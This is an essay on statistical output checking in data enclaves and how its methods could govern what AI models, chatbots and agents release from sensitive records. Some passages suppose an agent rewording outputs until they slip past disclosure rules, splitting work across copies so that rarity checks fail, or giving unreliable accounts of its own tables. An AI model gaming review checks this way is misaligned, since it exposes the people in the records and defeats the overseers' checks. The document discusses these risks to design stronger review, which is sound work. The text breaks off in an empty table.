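# Lessons from statistical output checking for reviewing what AI systems may release

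## What output checking is, and what an AI system may release

Statistical offices, health services and tax authorities hold detailed records about people and firms. Researchers want to study these records, but the law, or a promise to the people who supplied them, forbids publishing them. One solution is a data enclave, a secure environment where approved people analyse confidential records that may not leave. (In Britain it is usually called a "trusted research environment", and elsewhere often a "research data centre".) Researchers take away only results, such as a table, a chart or a fitted statistical model. In output checking, somebody examines each result before it leaves to see whether it reveals something about a person or firm.

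Enclaves are now routine. ONS, the UK's Office for National Statistics, counted 868 active research projects in its enclave in July 2026. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) lists centres in countries including the United States, Canada, the Netherlands, Italy, Germany and Denmark. Early enclaves required researchers to travel to the statistical office. Many now let them log in from their own desks, over a connection that transmits pictures of the screen but no data.

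An AI system can now do much of the work that researchers used to do. A hospital group might train a model on its patients' letters, let staff question a chatbot that searches them, or have a model summarise a thousand complaints. It might also give these records to an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps and runs code as it goes. Each use produces something that draws on a sensitive corpus, a body of records or documents whose contents must not be revealed about identifiable people or firms. Somebody must then decide whether to release it, change it or hold it back, a decision called release review here. The question is which output checking practices would work for such releases, what resources they would need and what errors would result.

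### One request through an enclave

Researchers ask to take results out so they can continue working elsewhere, show them to a supervisor or funder, or publish them, according to the Department for Education's *Statistical Disclosure Control Policy for DfE data* (2026), which covers English education records in the ONS enclave.

OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on patients' health records, publishes its procedure in some detail. Its researchers never handle the raw records. They write code, the platform runs it, and they view the results inside the secure environment. A researcher with a table of hospital admissions by age and region, for example, first checks it herself and applies any protection it needs, such as rounding the counts. She then fills in a form explaining what each file shows and which protections she has applied. The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to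 keep private data safe* (2025), by the Oxford team that runs the platform, says that nobody may use OpenSAFELY without training in this kind of self-checking.

Two trained checkers now review the table separately. Each votes to approve it or request changes, and must add a comment when requesting changes. They see each other's votes only after both have finished, and if they disagree, they discuss the file until they agree. They can then release it, return it to the researcher with questions or, on rare occasions, reject the whole request, which OpenSAFELY's *Review a request* describes as irreversible.

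Many of the problems at this stage are clerical. OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* reports that about a quarter of rejected outputs fail for lack of context, because the researcher gave a wrong file path, used a column name nobody else can interpret, or didn't explain how a table differs from an earlier version. About another tenth arrive without the underlying data that the checkers need. Checkers can't tell whether a column is safe to release if they don't know what it means, so the request form matters nearly as much as the table.

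Enclaves differ in how they use a second checker. *Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024), a guide that draws on a meeting of 20 people from 15 organisations, regards two checkers as best practice but favours showing the second only what the first has passed. This saves work, but the guide concedes that it may also make the second checker overconfident. OpenSAFELY avoids this weakness by having its checkers vote separately.

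Some enclaves also used to check results at two stages. They released "intermediate" results after a light check so that colleagues could discuss them, and required a full check before publication. Green and colleagues report that researchers mostly followed this rule but regularly presented uncleared results to public audiences by mistake. The guide now recommends a single check. ONS has moved to one, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance*, and researchers can keep a cleared result indefinitely and share it within the terms of the project. *SAFE Outputs*, from HDR UK, the national institute for health data research, advises assuming that anything released could eventually become public. An organisation that plans to review its AI system's output lightly because the output is "only internal" would be repeating an arrangement that enclaves tried and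 have largely abandoned.

### What checkers look for

Output checking aims to prevent disclosure, which occurs when someone learns something confidential about an identifiable contributor from an output, alone or combined with other information. A contributor is a person or firm whose records were used to produce the output. The person who learns the information need not be hostile. The Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026), guidance for British government statisticians, covers both a journalist looking for a story and a friend or colleague who happens to recognise someone in a table.

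Hundepool and colleagues give an example in which a table breaks down 70 people in one area by sex and marital status, and only one of them is a single woman. A neighbour can identify her. This is identity disclosure, the linking of a released record or figure to a particular person. It does little harm in itself, because the neighbour already knew she was single. A second table adds weekly hours worked and shows that she is in the lowest band, 15 hours or fewer. The neighbour has now learned something new about her, which is attribute disclosure.

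Class disclosure means learning something about every member of a group, without having to pick anyone out, because all or none of them have a trait. In another of the handbook's tables, all six married people in an area work full time, so anyone who knows that a man lives there and is married can learn that he works full time. Hundepool and colleagues call this a much neglected threat. Ritchie (2023) is more relaxed about it in *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking*, a manual that accompanies a software project for partly automatic checking. For Ritchie, a class disclosure counts only if the trait is informative and outsiders can tell who belongs to the group. The fact that no patient over 80 has a living parent would not count, because it is not informative.

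Any of these disclosures may be primary, meaning that a single output is enough to cause it, or secondary, meaning that somebody has to combine the output with something else. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control for Outputs* (Griffiths, Greci and colleagues, 2019), written by people who run British enclaves, illustrates primary disclosure with a sector that contains two companies. If the sector's published turnover is £1,000,000 and Company A knows that its own was £400,000, it can subtract to find that its rival's was exactly £600,000.

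For the secondary sort, take two harmless-looking figures from Hundepool and colleagues: 22 people both live and work in a certain area, and 21 men do. Together they isolate one woman. Differencing, which means subtracting one released result from a nearly identical one, works in the same way. No amount of staring at either figure alone would bring the woman to light; the checker has to know what else is already out. (Statisticians also speak of primary and secondary *suppression*, which is about blanking out cells in a table and is a separate matter.)

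### The other four protections

Output checking is the last in a series of controls, and its designers never meant it to work alone. The Five Safes framework is the usual way to describe these controls. It began in 2003 as part of a proposal to the ONS board for a virtual research data centre, and it then had four parts: projects, people, settings and outputs. "Safe data" had been added by 2008. *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) phrases each part as a question and compares how strongly it applies when the same dataset is released in different ways.

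| Protection | Question | Open data on the web | Licensed download | Enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | None | Some (online application) | High (application with human review) |
| People | How far can one trust the users? | None | Some (licence) | High (compulsory training) |
| Settings | How much does the environment protect the data? | None | Some (online guidance) | High (isolated environment) |
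| Data | Is the level of detail appropriate? | Very high (full anonymisation) | High (little geographical detail, for example) | Minimal (names and other direct identifiers removed) |
| Outputs | How much risk remains in what leaves? | None | None | High (people review every output) |

Stricter control in one column allows looser control in another. All the protection for open data has to be in the data themselves, because nobody controls what happens after release. An enclave can leave the records almost whole because it controls nearly everything else. Output checking happens last, but Green and Ritchie hold that none of the five takes precedence. Still, it has fairly little to do in an enclave. By the time a table reaches a checker, somebody has approved the project and trained the researcher, and the checker can assume the request is honest. Ritchie adds that good statistics describe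 groups and seldom reveal information about an individual, even before they are checked.

Critics have objected that "safe" is either an impossible absolute or an empty label. Green and Ritchie answer that the Five Safes are adjustable scales, though they grant that an organisation can reduce them to box-ticking. They mention a British government body that declares itself "Five Safes compliant", a phrase they call meaningless. Their answer is reasonable, but they have a stake in the framework: both work at the University of the West of England, whose group trains output checkers (including OpenSAFELY's) and builds checking software. Treating the Five Safes as scales also doesn't establish how much extra output checking makes up for, say, untrained users. Green and Ritchie confine their paper to research because, they say, operational uses, including AI modelling, present different challenges.

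AI systems fall into that gap. For example, a hospital might give its staff a chatbot that searches patient letters. The users have had no training in disclosure, and nobody has approved the purpose of each question, yet the letters are as detailed as anything in an enclave. If the hospital opened the chatbot to the public, it would combine the data in the table's last column with controls close to those in the "open data" column. Output review would then have to provide protection that an enclave gets from its other controls.

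### Four things an AI system can release

Suppose first that the hospital group's data scientists train a model on its 100,000 discharge letters to predict which patients will be back within a month, and ask to take the model out of the enclave. It might go to another hospital, a software company or, if they post the file online, anyone. A checker who opens the file will find a great many numbers that no person could recognise as a patient. Even so, Green and colleagues warn that such a model may contain individual records, or allow someone to work them out. They write that specialists broadly agree on what is definitely safe and definitely unsafe, but that most models are likely to fall in a very large area between the two. The risk also depends on how the model is used, because a model that answers a limited number of monitored requests is less dangerous than the same model open to unlimited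 ones. The checker therefore has to judge the plan for using the model as well as the model itself, and the guide advises researchers to bring in machine-learning specialists before they build anything.

An answer to a question is the smallest kind of release. A ward manager types a question and reads the reply seconds later, without filling in a form or stating a purpose. That leaves no time for two people to vote on the reply, whereas OpenSAFELY aims to respond to its requests within five working days. The hidden risk lies mostly in what the manager already knows. For example, a reply might reveal that the only patient admitted from a certain village that week was treated for alcohol withdrawal. It contains no name, but it identifies the patient to anyone who knows that a colleague from that village was in hospital. A fluent reply also doesn't show how many letters it is based on, or what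 the same manager learned from the previous ten replies.

A report summarising many records has a wider audience, and there is more time to review it. A director asks for ten pages on what patients complain about, the board reads them, and a journalist may read them later. But it is less obvious what to review. The checker of a table can ask how many people are in each cell, whereas phrases such as "several patients" or "a mother of twins" come without counts. A sentence such as "everyone on the unit described feeling unsafe" is a class disclosure in prose, and a detail on page two can identify someone when combined with one on page nine. Green and colleagues advise enclaves to check statistics rather than whole papers, partly because papers give the checker a lot of text to sift through and may still leave out the necessary counts. Enclaves can't follow that advice for a written summary,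 because the text is the result. Green and colleagues found few guidelines for qualitative material in general, and they tell enclaves that host it to be ready to write their own.

The last case is a file that an agent has made inside the enclave. A researcher sets the task, and the agent produces a spreadsheet, slides or a notebook that mixes code with results. The researcher is formally both the requester and the first recipient. But the agent chose the steps, so the researcher may not know about a hidden worksheet, an intermediate table at the bottom of a notebook, or the data points stored behind a chart.

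Human researchers produce files like this too, and enclaves have rules for them. The research data centres of German official statistics, as Hundepool and colleagues describe them, accept charts only in a format from which nobody can extract the underlying values, and they require the number of cases behind every result. OpenSAFELY restricts the types of file that may leave. These rules should transfer to agents fairly easily, because they apply to the file regardless of who produced it. The request form is harder to transfer, because it works only if the person filling it in did the analysis and can answer questions about it. If the agent also writes the description, the checkers have no independent account of what is in the file, and OpenSAFELY's rejection figures suggest that they rely heavily on that account.

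## Which outputs need review, and whether by rule or by judgement

Checkers sort requests to decide how closely to study each file. They consider the kind of statistic it contains, because some kinds can hardly reveal anyone, and how much thought the decision will take. Either a fixed rule or a person then determines whether the file is released, and enclaves disagree about how much to leave to the person.

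### Safe and unsafe statistics

In output checking, a statistic is "safe" if its mathematical form leaves no realistic way to trace it back to a contributor, whatever the data. All other statistics are "unsafe", which only means that somebody has to check the particular table or chart before release.

The mean is unsafe. Ritchie imagines a village of 16 people whose mean earnings are £49,125. A researcher drops the highest earner as an outlier and reports a mean of £32,400 for the other 15. Anyone can multiply each mean by its number of people and subtract:

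16 × £49,125 − 15 × £32,400 = £300,000

If two groups differ by only one person, their mean earnings and sizes can reveal exactly what that person earned. Sometimes a single mean is enough to reveal someone's pay, because it covers only one person or because one resident is a professional footballer who earns far more than everyone else.

A regression coefficient is safe. Suppose the researcher estimates how pay changes with age across a large group. The slope is

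b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where xᵢ is each person's age, yᵢ is their pay, and x̄ and ȳ are the two averages. If one more person joins the group, both averages move, so every term in both sums changes. Subtracting the old slope from the new one gives a number that mixes the newcomer's age and pay with everybody else's. Further explanatory variables tangle the mixture more. Ritchie therefore lets checkers release coefficients without knowing anything about the underlying data.

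Checkers still watch for two kinds of model. The first estimates almost as many quantities as there are people in the data, so somebody who knew the explanatory values could solve for the outcome. Enclaves commonly ask for at least ten more observations than estimated quantities. The second is built only from categories and includes every combination of them, which makes it equivalent to a table. Ritchie gives the example of a regression of wages on being male, being white and being both. Adding its estimates together gives the average wage in each of four groups, and most candidates who were shown it in an exam for output checkers didn't notice this.

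Ritchie keeps the "safe" label despite such cases, because a genuine researcher would have to do remarkably bad statistics to cause harm with them. The label therefore depends on an assumption about researchers' behaviour as well as on algebra. Ritchie accepts that somebody could design a regression to release one chosen value, but sees no reason why an enclave researcher would bother, since she can already look at the records. People who send code to a server without seeing the data have slightly more reason to try, and for them Ritchie relies on the server's log of all code. A chatbot user is in a similar position if the chatbot can run calculations on records that the user may not open. A hospital that wanted to treat coefficients as safe in that setting would need a similar log.

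### Grouping statistics by risk

Analysts use too many statistics for anyone to write separate rules for each. In 2023 SACRO, the project behind Ritchie's guide, grouped them into "statbarns", short for statistical barns, by analogy with a farmer who houses each kind of animal separately. Statistics in the same statbarn share a mathematical form, disclosure risks and remedies. Pie charts, histograms and scatter plots belong with frequency tables because each is a way of counting people. Means and totals share a statbarn because anyone who knows the number of people can turn one into the other.

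| Rating | Statbarns |
|---|---|
| Unsafe | Frequencies; means and totals; maxima and minima; medians and percentiles; odds and risk ratios; survival tables |
| Safe | Regression and correlation coefficients; hypothesis tests; standard deviation and other measures of shape; the mode; concentration indexes such as the Herfindahl index; the Gini coefficient |
| Not yet analysed, so treated as unsafe | Linked or multi-level tables; cluster analysis |

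Two of the safe barns, hypothesis tests and coefficients, contain 77 of the 110 statistics on Ritchie's list, so the scheme saves a lot of checking. But in 2023 Ritchie marked five of the six safe barns as provisional, meaning that the analysis was new and needed more work. By July 2025, 12 of the 14 barns had full descriptions, according to *Quantitative Data*, a page on a website for output checkers.

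For unfamiliar outputs, the scheme has reviewers ask which known statistic carries the same risk, instead of the more open question of whether the output could reveal anyone. This is a useful habit for release review, but the existing barns are of limited use there because none of the fourteen covers a trained machine-learning model or a paragraph of prose.

### Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens

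The effort a request needs depends on more than the statistic. Alves and Ritchie (2020), in *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens*, borrowed a scheme from factory management that sorts customers' orders by how predictable they are. The percentages they give come from experience, not from a count.

| Type | Share of requests | Example | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | 80–90% | A small table with large counts; regression coefficients | Software, or a junior checker who can recognise the output and follow a rule |
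| Repeater | 10–20% | A graph; several linked tables; a table below the threshold whose author asks for an exception | A checker who knows the data and is competent, though not expert, in statistics |
| Stranger | 1–2% | A statistic the team has never seen | Technical staff, who also write a guideline for next time |
| Alien | No estimate | Individual records; interview quotes; video | Managers, who decide whether the enclave should release such things at all |

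A table with a very small count in one cell is a runner if the researcher doesn't ask for an exception, because the checker rejects it. If she does ask, it becomes a repeater. Researchers therefore decide how much of a checker's attention to use, and they learn that they get ordinary requests back sooner. A type of output should be a stranger only once. After a team reviews its first heat map, it can class all later ones as runners, but it will still need to look at each box plot.

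Researchers could also do some of the sorting themselves by putting their runners in one bundle and everything else in another. In their 2024 guide for data services, Green and colleagues recommend exploring this, but they knew of no organisation that required it.

### One table under two systems

In rules-based checking, the checker applies yes-or-no criteria without exception. In principles-based checking, the same criteria are rules of thumb. A researcher may ask the checker to set a criterion aside if the output is non-disclosive, the detail is important to her work, and she rarely makes such requests. No manual defines "important" or "rare", so the researcher and checker negotiate.

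Alves and Ritchie compare the systems on an invented table of diabetes and a genetic marker:

| | Has the marker | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Men with diabetes | 18 | 2 |
| Men without diabetes | 72 | 684 |
| Women with diabetes | 21 | 5 |
| Women without diabetes | 64 | 502 |

Suppose the threshold, the minimum number of contributors a released figure must rest on, is three. A rules-based checker sees the 2 and rejects the table. The researcher can combine men and women and resubmit the table, which now shows 39 people with diabetes who have the marker and 7 who don't. She gets a table out but loses the comparison between the sexes. The rule applies even if that comparison was the point of her study.

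A principles-based checker also starts by refusing outputs below a threshold, often a stricter one. Ten is common, because blocking too much is acceptable in an enclave where researchers can appeal. At ten, the count of 5 also fails, and so would the merged count of 7, but the researcher can now argue for release.

Ritchie tells checkers to ask about importance first, so that they don't spend time assessing risk for a request that isn't worth it. A journal's demand for the full table is a good reason to request it, but not having had time to tidy up is a bad one. The checker then considers disclosure. A neighbour who knows that a man took part in the study and has diabetes can place him among 20 men. To place him among the two men in the cell, the neighbour would already have to know that he lacks the marker, which is all the neighbour could learn from the cell. The checker could reasonably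 release the table if the participants came from all over the country, but she might not if they all attended one small clinic. Finally, she considers how often this researcher asks, and she can turn down even a harmless table if the requests have become a habit.

The table does carry a risk, but it is different from the one the rule flags. Since 18 of the 20 men have the marker, the neighbour learns that the man very probably has it too. *Understanding output checking* (Green, Ritchie and Smith, 2020), a report for the EU's statistical office, points out that some statistical offices count this as class disclosure. Others do so only if all or none of the group have the marker. The checker can therefore use her discretion to be stricter than the rules as well as more lenient. She can refuse a table that passes every rule, or ask for a higher threshold because the data are unusually sensitive.

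Simple rules miss other disclosures too. If the researcher reports that 90% of 20 diagnosed men have the marker, the only count shown is 20, but readers can still work out that two men don't have it. In another of Alves and Ritchie's tables, all 20 men with diabetes are overweight, which is a class disclosure that no minimum count will catch.

A ban on zeros would catch that case but would also stop harmless tables, such as the one in *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) showing that nobody born without an organ has cancer of that organ. Rewording can also get the same information past a ban. In the Eurostat report, Green and colleagues note that the rule would stop "0% of this group had a college education", but that a checker could easily miss the same fact in a statement that 37% left school with no qualifications and 63% had school qualifications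 but nothing higher.

An enclave can write longer rules to cover such cases. Alves and Ritchie report an attempt in which a clear 17-word threshold rule grew to 47 words and then needed a specialist to interpret it.

### The case for fixed rules

Principles-based checking has more vocal advocates, most of them at the University of the West of England. Outside that group, support for fixed rules shows mainly in what organisations do. The most persuasive example is microdata.no, a service that Statistics Norway developed with the Norwegian Center for Research Data. Users analyse data they can't see, and software makes every release decision. If a type of output has no rule, the system doesn't produce it. The rules are strict, and Alves and Ritchie report an initial minimum of 1,000 observations for a table. Yet users liked the service, apparently because they saw each decision at once and could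 adjust. Alves and Ritchie call it extremely efficient, and their praise carries more weight because they favour principles-based checking.

LISSY, which serves researchers who study income and wealth across countries, also uses software to apply simple rules but can set a job aside for a person to review. It discourages researchers from waiting for that review by telling them immediately what failed, so that they can rewrite their code. It handled 73,000 jobs in 2018 with a small staff.

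Fixed rules also suit official statistics. A national office publishes the same tables every year from several sources and production teams, and *Quantitative Data* identifies consistency across years, sources and teams as the attraction of rules. Data suppliers find rules easy to understand, and an organisation can fairly quickly train staff to apply them.

In research enclaves, however, Alves and Ritchie say that almost every rules-based organisation they know lets researchers argue for exceptions informally. They call this "ad hoc" checking and think it combines the weaknesses of both systems. Any request might lead to an exception, so every checker needs the skills to judge one, although official policy assumes that no checker needs them. Researchers can't predict the answer, and Green and colleagues add in their 2024 guide that people may be treated unequally because nobody has written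 down the grounds for decisions. Alves and Ritchie accept that an ad hoc system may be the cheapest choice for a service with few requests.

Review by judgement requires checkers with statistical training and researchers who have learned when and how to ask, and it relies on the researchers' good faith. Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2026), in *ReLEAF*, a study of access to Japanese education records, object that enclaves depend too heavily on researchers' trustworthiness once they are inside. They would instead let researchers explore synthetic data, which are artificial records that a program generates to resemble the real ones. The program works under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one contributor's data can change the output. Researchers then ask for a check on the real data only for findings they need to confirm. A person still has to judge each request, but there is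 much less to review.

Their first trial also gives a small reason to doubt that requesters learn quickly from practice. Four graduate students made 38 requests over five weeks. Reviewers rejected four, and the students withdrew eight more after reading comments from language models that checked each request first. The approval rate did not rise during the study. Four students are too few to settle the matter, but advocates of principles-based checking rely heavily on researchers learning what will pass.

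Practice has moved towards judgement. A 2016 survey of 12 centres found them evenly divided between rules and the "principles-based" approach, which relies more on judgement. By 2020, according to the Eurostat report, most European centres claimed to be principles-based, with France an exception. The label covered quite different practices, however. *Quantitative Data* lists all the major UK enclaves in social science and public health as principles-based except Northern Ireland's. Some organisations avoid the choice by checking less. Denmark checks everything from inexperienced researchers and a random sample from the rest, and the European Central Bank, Belgium and Sweden trust researchers to check their own work.

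Nobody has properly compared the error rates of review by rule and review by judgement. Alves and Ritchie admit that methodological problems hinder a comparison, and their argument that judgement is both safer and cheaper is mostly theoretical. The safety argument is convincing where requesters are honest and few. A rule without exceptions has to protect contributors and let useful results through, and any threshold that does one well does the other badly. If researchers can appeal, the threshold only has to protect contributors.

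### Who has to prove what

A checker who decides by judgement needs a default. A default-closed checker refuses an output until somebody shows that it carries no meaningful risk. A default-open checker releases it unless somebody can describe a plausible chain of events that ends in disclosure. Ritchie prefers the default-open approach, arguing that nobody can prove the absence of risk and that each answered "what if" leads to another.

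One of Ritchie's examples is a scatter plot from 2002 of hourly pay against age, in which a single 19-year-old earns about £70 an hour. The person might be an actor or a footballer. A default-closed checker would have to rule that out before releasing the plot. A default-open checker accepts the possibility, but releases the plot because she finds no likely way for anyone to identify the person from it. She would still ask whether the data came from a single company, because everybody there might know who the highest earner was.

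This seems to contradict the Eurostat report, in which Green, Ritchie and Smith say that an unsafe statistic may be released only after someone demonstrates that it has no significant risk. The two are consistent if a table below the threshold is withheld by default, and the presumption of safety applies only after the researcher has asked for an exception and given a good reason.

Some statisticians dislike the whole approach. In *Confidentiality and linked data*, Ritchie and Smith (2019) argue that the risk in research outputs is unknowable because each analyst selects and transforms the data in her own way. Traditional modellers of disclosure risk object to this, they write, but have struggled to produce a model that handles large volumes of output as quickly and safely. This is one side's account, but it does identify what default-open review needs, a low initial risk, which research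 statistics usually have.

An AI system's releases may not all deserve the same presumption. A table that an agent makes from 100,000 letters is like any other table, and a checker can reasonably presume that it's harmless once it passes the threshold. But a chatbot's answer that draws on one patient's letter is about an individual, so the system should withhold it unless the person asking has a right to that patient's information.

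Whether an output appears to identify someone also matters. Ritchie imagines a street poll in Cardiff in which exactly one person who speaks no Welsh supports independence. Hardly anyone could identify that person, but a reader might say "that must be so-and-so" and complain, and the data owner would have to defend itself even if the reader were wrong. Summaries of complaints or medical notes would be prone to this problem, since a vivid detail can convince several readers that they recognise someone.

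### Numbers or whole documents

Most of this sorting assumes that the checker is looking at a statistic, which is another reason checkers prefer bare statistics to finished papers. Software that checks outputs automatically works only on statistics. An article also usually goes through conference slides and several drafts, and an enclave that clears whole documents must decide whether each revision must be resubmitted in full. When checkers read complete papers, researchers can also come to treat them as proofreaders or referees. In their 2024 guide, Green and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that some researchers take less care when they think the enclave is checking quality.

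There are also serious arguments for reviewing papers rather than statistics alone. A paper gives the checker context and lets them catch a careless sentence about an unusual participant. It should also contain only the results its argument needs. Researchers who submit statistics alone often leave out the context, as OpenSAFELY's rejections show. They may also request a table for a presentation and then a slightly different version for the article, or add revealing commentary after release.

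An AI system could produce a written report in two stages. It would first submit the figures it intends to use, each with the count behind it, and checkers would check these as they would any table. A second model, with access to the cleared figures but not to the records, would then write the text. It couldn't leak a patient's details, because it would never have seen them. However, the report would lose the individual stories, and those may be why the director asked for it.

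### Sorting what an AI system releases

The four request types offer a starting point for release review, if a single AI release can fall into more than one of them.

| Release | How to sort it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A trained model | A stranger at first. Later models built and used in the same way could become repeaters | A machine-learning specialist, together with whoever is responsible for the records |
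| An answer to a question | A runner if it contains only counts or averages that software can check; an alien if it repeats or paraphrases a record | Software for the figures. For text, managers settle in advance who may ask about whom |
| A report on many records | Figures are runners or repeaters. Claims such as "most patients" go back for a count. Quotations and individual cases are aliens | A junior checker for the figures and a trained reader for the rest |
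| A file made by an agent | Unpack it and sort each table, chart and note separately. Hidden or unrecognised content stops the whole file | Software for unpacking, and a checker for whatever the software can't classify |

The weakest point of this proposed sorting is its assumption about how many outputs fall into each category. Alves and Ritchie's system saves effort because eight or nine requests in ten are runners. An agent that mostly produces tables might have a similar share of runners, but a chatbot that answers questions about letters might produce almost nothing but aliens. Alves and Ritchie don't necessarily forbid aliens, but they think an alien raises a question about the facility's purpose that its managers have to answer. Managers can do that for the occasional request to export interview quotes, but not thousands of times a day, so a hospital would have to decide once, before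 it switched the chatbot on. It might, for example, let clinicians see text about their own patients and give everybody else only counts.

### When requests cost nothing

The conditions "important" and "rare" limit the demands on checkers' attention by making a researcher who wants an exception write a case and wait longer for an answer. She therefore asks only when the detail matters to her, which is why Alves and Ritchie are content to let researchers decide what is important.

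An agent can justify its outputs with hardly any effort. If its user wants 200 tables, it can write a fluent, specific reason for each in minutes. The reasons may be true, since every table could support some sentence in the final report. But the checker can no longer treat a justification as evidence that someone cared enough about the table to write one.

Rarity fails as a test for a different reason. Checkers judge it for each researcher, whom they come to know. An agent may start a fresh session for every task or divide the work among several copies of itself, and each copy would be making its first request, even if nobody intended to evade the check. Penalties also lose their force. Green and colleagues' 2024 guide lists delay, retraining and loss of access as responses to researchers who won't cooperate, and suggests opening the conversation with some version of "it's your own time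 you're wasting". Software doesn't lose time in the way a researcher does. The guide also considers it reasonable, on good evidence, to assume that researchers tell the truth when they ask for an exception. But that evidence concerns trained people who could lose their access, so it doesn't show whether an agent's account of its own table is accurate.

To keep exceptions rare, the enclave should count them by project and name a person responsible for each project. If a project may have, say, five exceptions a quarter, however many agents work on it, somebody has to choose which five results matter most. That choice gives reviewers information that they can't get from a justification that takes no effort to write, and it also gives "important" a meaning. The enclave loses some flexibility, because a project with a good case for a sixth exception has to wait or appeal to a manager.

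Whether an output counts as non-disclosive should depend on evidence that the requester didn't write. The enclave can run the code and calculate the counts itself, and the checker can ignore the agent's prose about them. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) supports this with an experiment on eight research packages with planted faults of method and eight clean ones. A fixed program that compared each package with the approved study plan blocked all eight faulty packages and none of the clean ones. Eighteen AI judges, who didn't have the same access to the plan, flagged a defect in 104 of 144 faulty cases, abstained in 32, and never declared a faulty package clean. The comparison was deliberately unequal, because the program applied the rule written for each planted fault. None of the faults concerned disclosure. Still, the result suggests that an independent record of what was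 approved helps a reviewer more than a closer reading of what the requester submitted.

Ito and colleagues' design offers another way to reduce the number of outputs that need review. An agent could run thousands of analyses on synthetic data without review, and a person would pick the few worth confirming on the real records. But in an earlier study by the same group, only 36% of researchers' analyses of synthetic data held up on the real data. The students in the *ReLEAF* trial also noticed that the synthetic data tended to confirm hypotheses that the real data then failed to support. An agent that explored such data alone might bring its user a list of attractive findings that were mostly wrong.

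Fixed rules seem to suit AI agents better than human researchers, because much of the extra work falls on the requester. A researcher might spend an afternoon merging categories and rerunning an analysis, while an agent can do it in seconds. The Norwegian approach of strict limits and immediate answers would therefore suit an agent well. But an agent with instant feedback can keep rewording until something passes, and may settle on the equivalent of the 37% and 63% in the Eurostat example without intending to deceive. An enclave would have to limit the number of attempts and have a person look at any output that passed only after several refusals. When an agent makes a request on its own, the enclave could also let checkers refuse an output that meets every rule, but not release one that breaks a rule. A named person would have to request such a release.

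## Minimum counts and dominance limits

Every rule for releasing outputs needs numbers, whether software enforces it or a checker treats it as a rule of thumb. Enclaves mostly rely on two numbers, a minimum count (the threshold) and a dominance limit, which caps the share of a figure that can come from its largest one or two contributors.

### Why three is the minimum

In the example of a sector with two companies, each could find the other's turnover by subtracting its own from the published total. Griffiths and colleagues then add a third company, which brings the total to £1,200,000. Company A can still subtract its own £400,000, but it learns only that the other two have a combined turnover of £800,000. Three is therefore the smallest number of contributors at which none of them, acting alone, can work out another's exact value. Ritchie (2022), in *10 is the safest number that there's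 ever been*, calls three the only threshold with an objective basis.

The argument assumes that contributors don't pool what they know. If companies B, C and D shared their turnover figures, they could work out A's in a cell of four, so the minimum would have to be five. The same reasoning can push the minimum ever higher. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of the handbook by Hundepool and colleagues, gives the example of a cell of 100 companies. If 99 of them are on the stock market and publish their figures, anybody can subtract the sum of those figures from the cell total to find the last company's. A statistical office that wanted to guard against pooling would then need a minimum of 101.

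A minimum count of three can also be stricter than necessary. A count of one identifies somebody only if nobody else in the population fits the category, or if the reader knows that a particular person who fits it is in the data. For British household surveys, which usually sample a small part of the population, the Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026) accepts cells of two when nobody is likely to know who took part, and cells of three when somebody might. Courts don't always treat small counts as personal information. Britain's Department of Health once withheld figures on abortions after 24 weeks because some categories contained only a few cases. According to Griffiths and colleagues, the High Court ruled that the department should publish them because the statistics were anonymous.

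### How ten became the usual choice

Most enclaves set their minimum count above three, mainly to reduce the risk of differencing. Two tables that differ by one person can expose that person whether the counts are 3 and 4 or 23 and 24, but differences of exactly one are less common when every cell has to be large.

Ritchie traces the popularity of ten as a minimum count to a decision at ONS. Until 2003, ONS required three for research outputs, as it did for official statistics. The team running its enclave thought that three was too low and that it didn't show they took output control seriously. One researcher already used ten as a personal threshold, a straw poll of other users suggested they would accept it, and it became the rule. Simulations from the time suggested that differencing became much less likely above five or six, but they are now lost. Ten has since become the most common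 threshold for research outputs, and Ritchie knows of no reason for this except that other people use it. Ritchie has seen trainers defend it as if it had "some inherent, magical power", and reports that they always lose the argument.

Ritchie then tested whether higher thresholds work as people expect. The study generated random datasets of 500 to 10,000 people, tabulated them and hid every cell below a threshold, which varied from 3 to 30. It then calculated what a reader could still work out, running each setting 1,000 times. The results depended on what counted as a failure.

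Higher thresholds help if the aim is to keep counts of one or two from being revealed. In one test, a reader used the row totals of one table to recover hidden cells in another. With 500 people, the share of trials that revealed no ones or twos was 22% at a threshold of 3, 57% at 10 and 93% at 30. But some data owners object if any count below their threshold is revealed, and by that standard a higher threshold can make things worse. With 5,000 people, the same method recovered no hidden cells at a threshold of 3 and almost none at 10, but it recovered some in half the trials at 30. The lower thresholds hid almost no cells, while a threshold of 30 left many rows with a single hidden cell, which the reader could calculate using a total from the other table.

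Another test concerned figures that a table leaves out, such as the two men without the marker when a researcher reports only that 90% of 20 men have it. Raising the threshold barely helped. With 5,000 people, the share of trials that exposed no counts of one or two was 28% at thresholds of 3, 10 and 15, and 36% at 30. Ritchie suggests that clearer instructions to checkers, or software that requires complete categories, might do more than a higher threshold.

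Real data caused fewer problems than simulated data. A labour survey of about 19,000 people posed almost no risk. But in a set of 686 charity accounts, every count left out of the table fell below the threshold, at every threshold from 6 to 25.

Ritchie found no threshold at which risk drops sharply, and no evidence that 10 is better or worse than other numbers. It is clearer that high thresholds hide more of a table. In one set of simulated tables for 500 people, every cell stayed visible in 49% of trials with a threshold of 3, but in only 4% with a threshold of 10. The simulations used simple tables and hid small cells without trying other protections, so they don't show how a threshold performs alongside rounding or merged categories.

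### Values now in force

No calculation settles which number to use, so offices have made different choices. Statistics Iceland's *SDC Guidelines for Research Outputs dissemination and/or publication* (2025) gives researchers a range, and the office can assign each project a confidential number within it. Linehan and Dineen's *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, written for Ireland's Central Statistics Office, leaves the number to the staff responsible for each dataset, who must record their reasons.

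| Body and type of output | Threshold | Variations |
|---|---|---|
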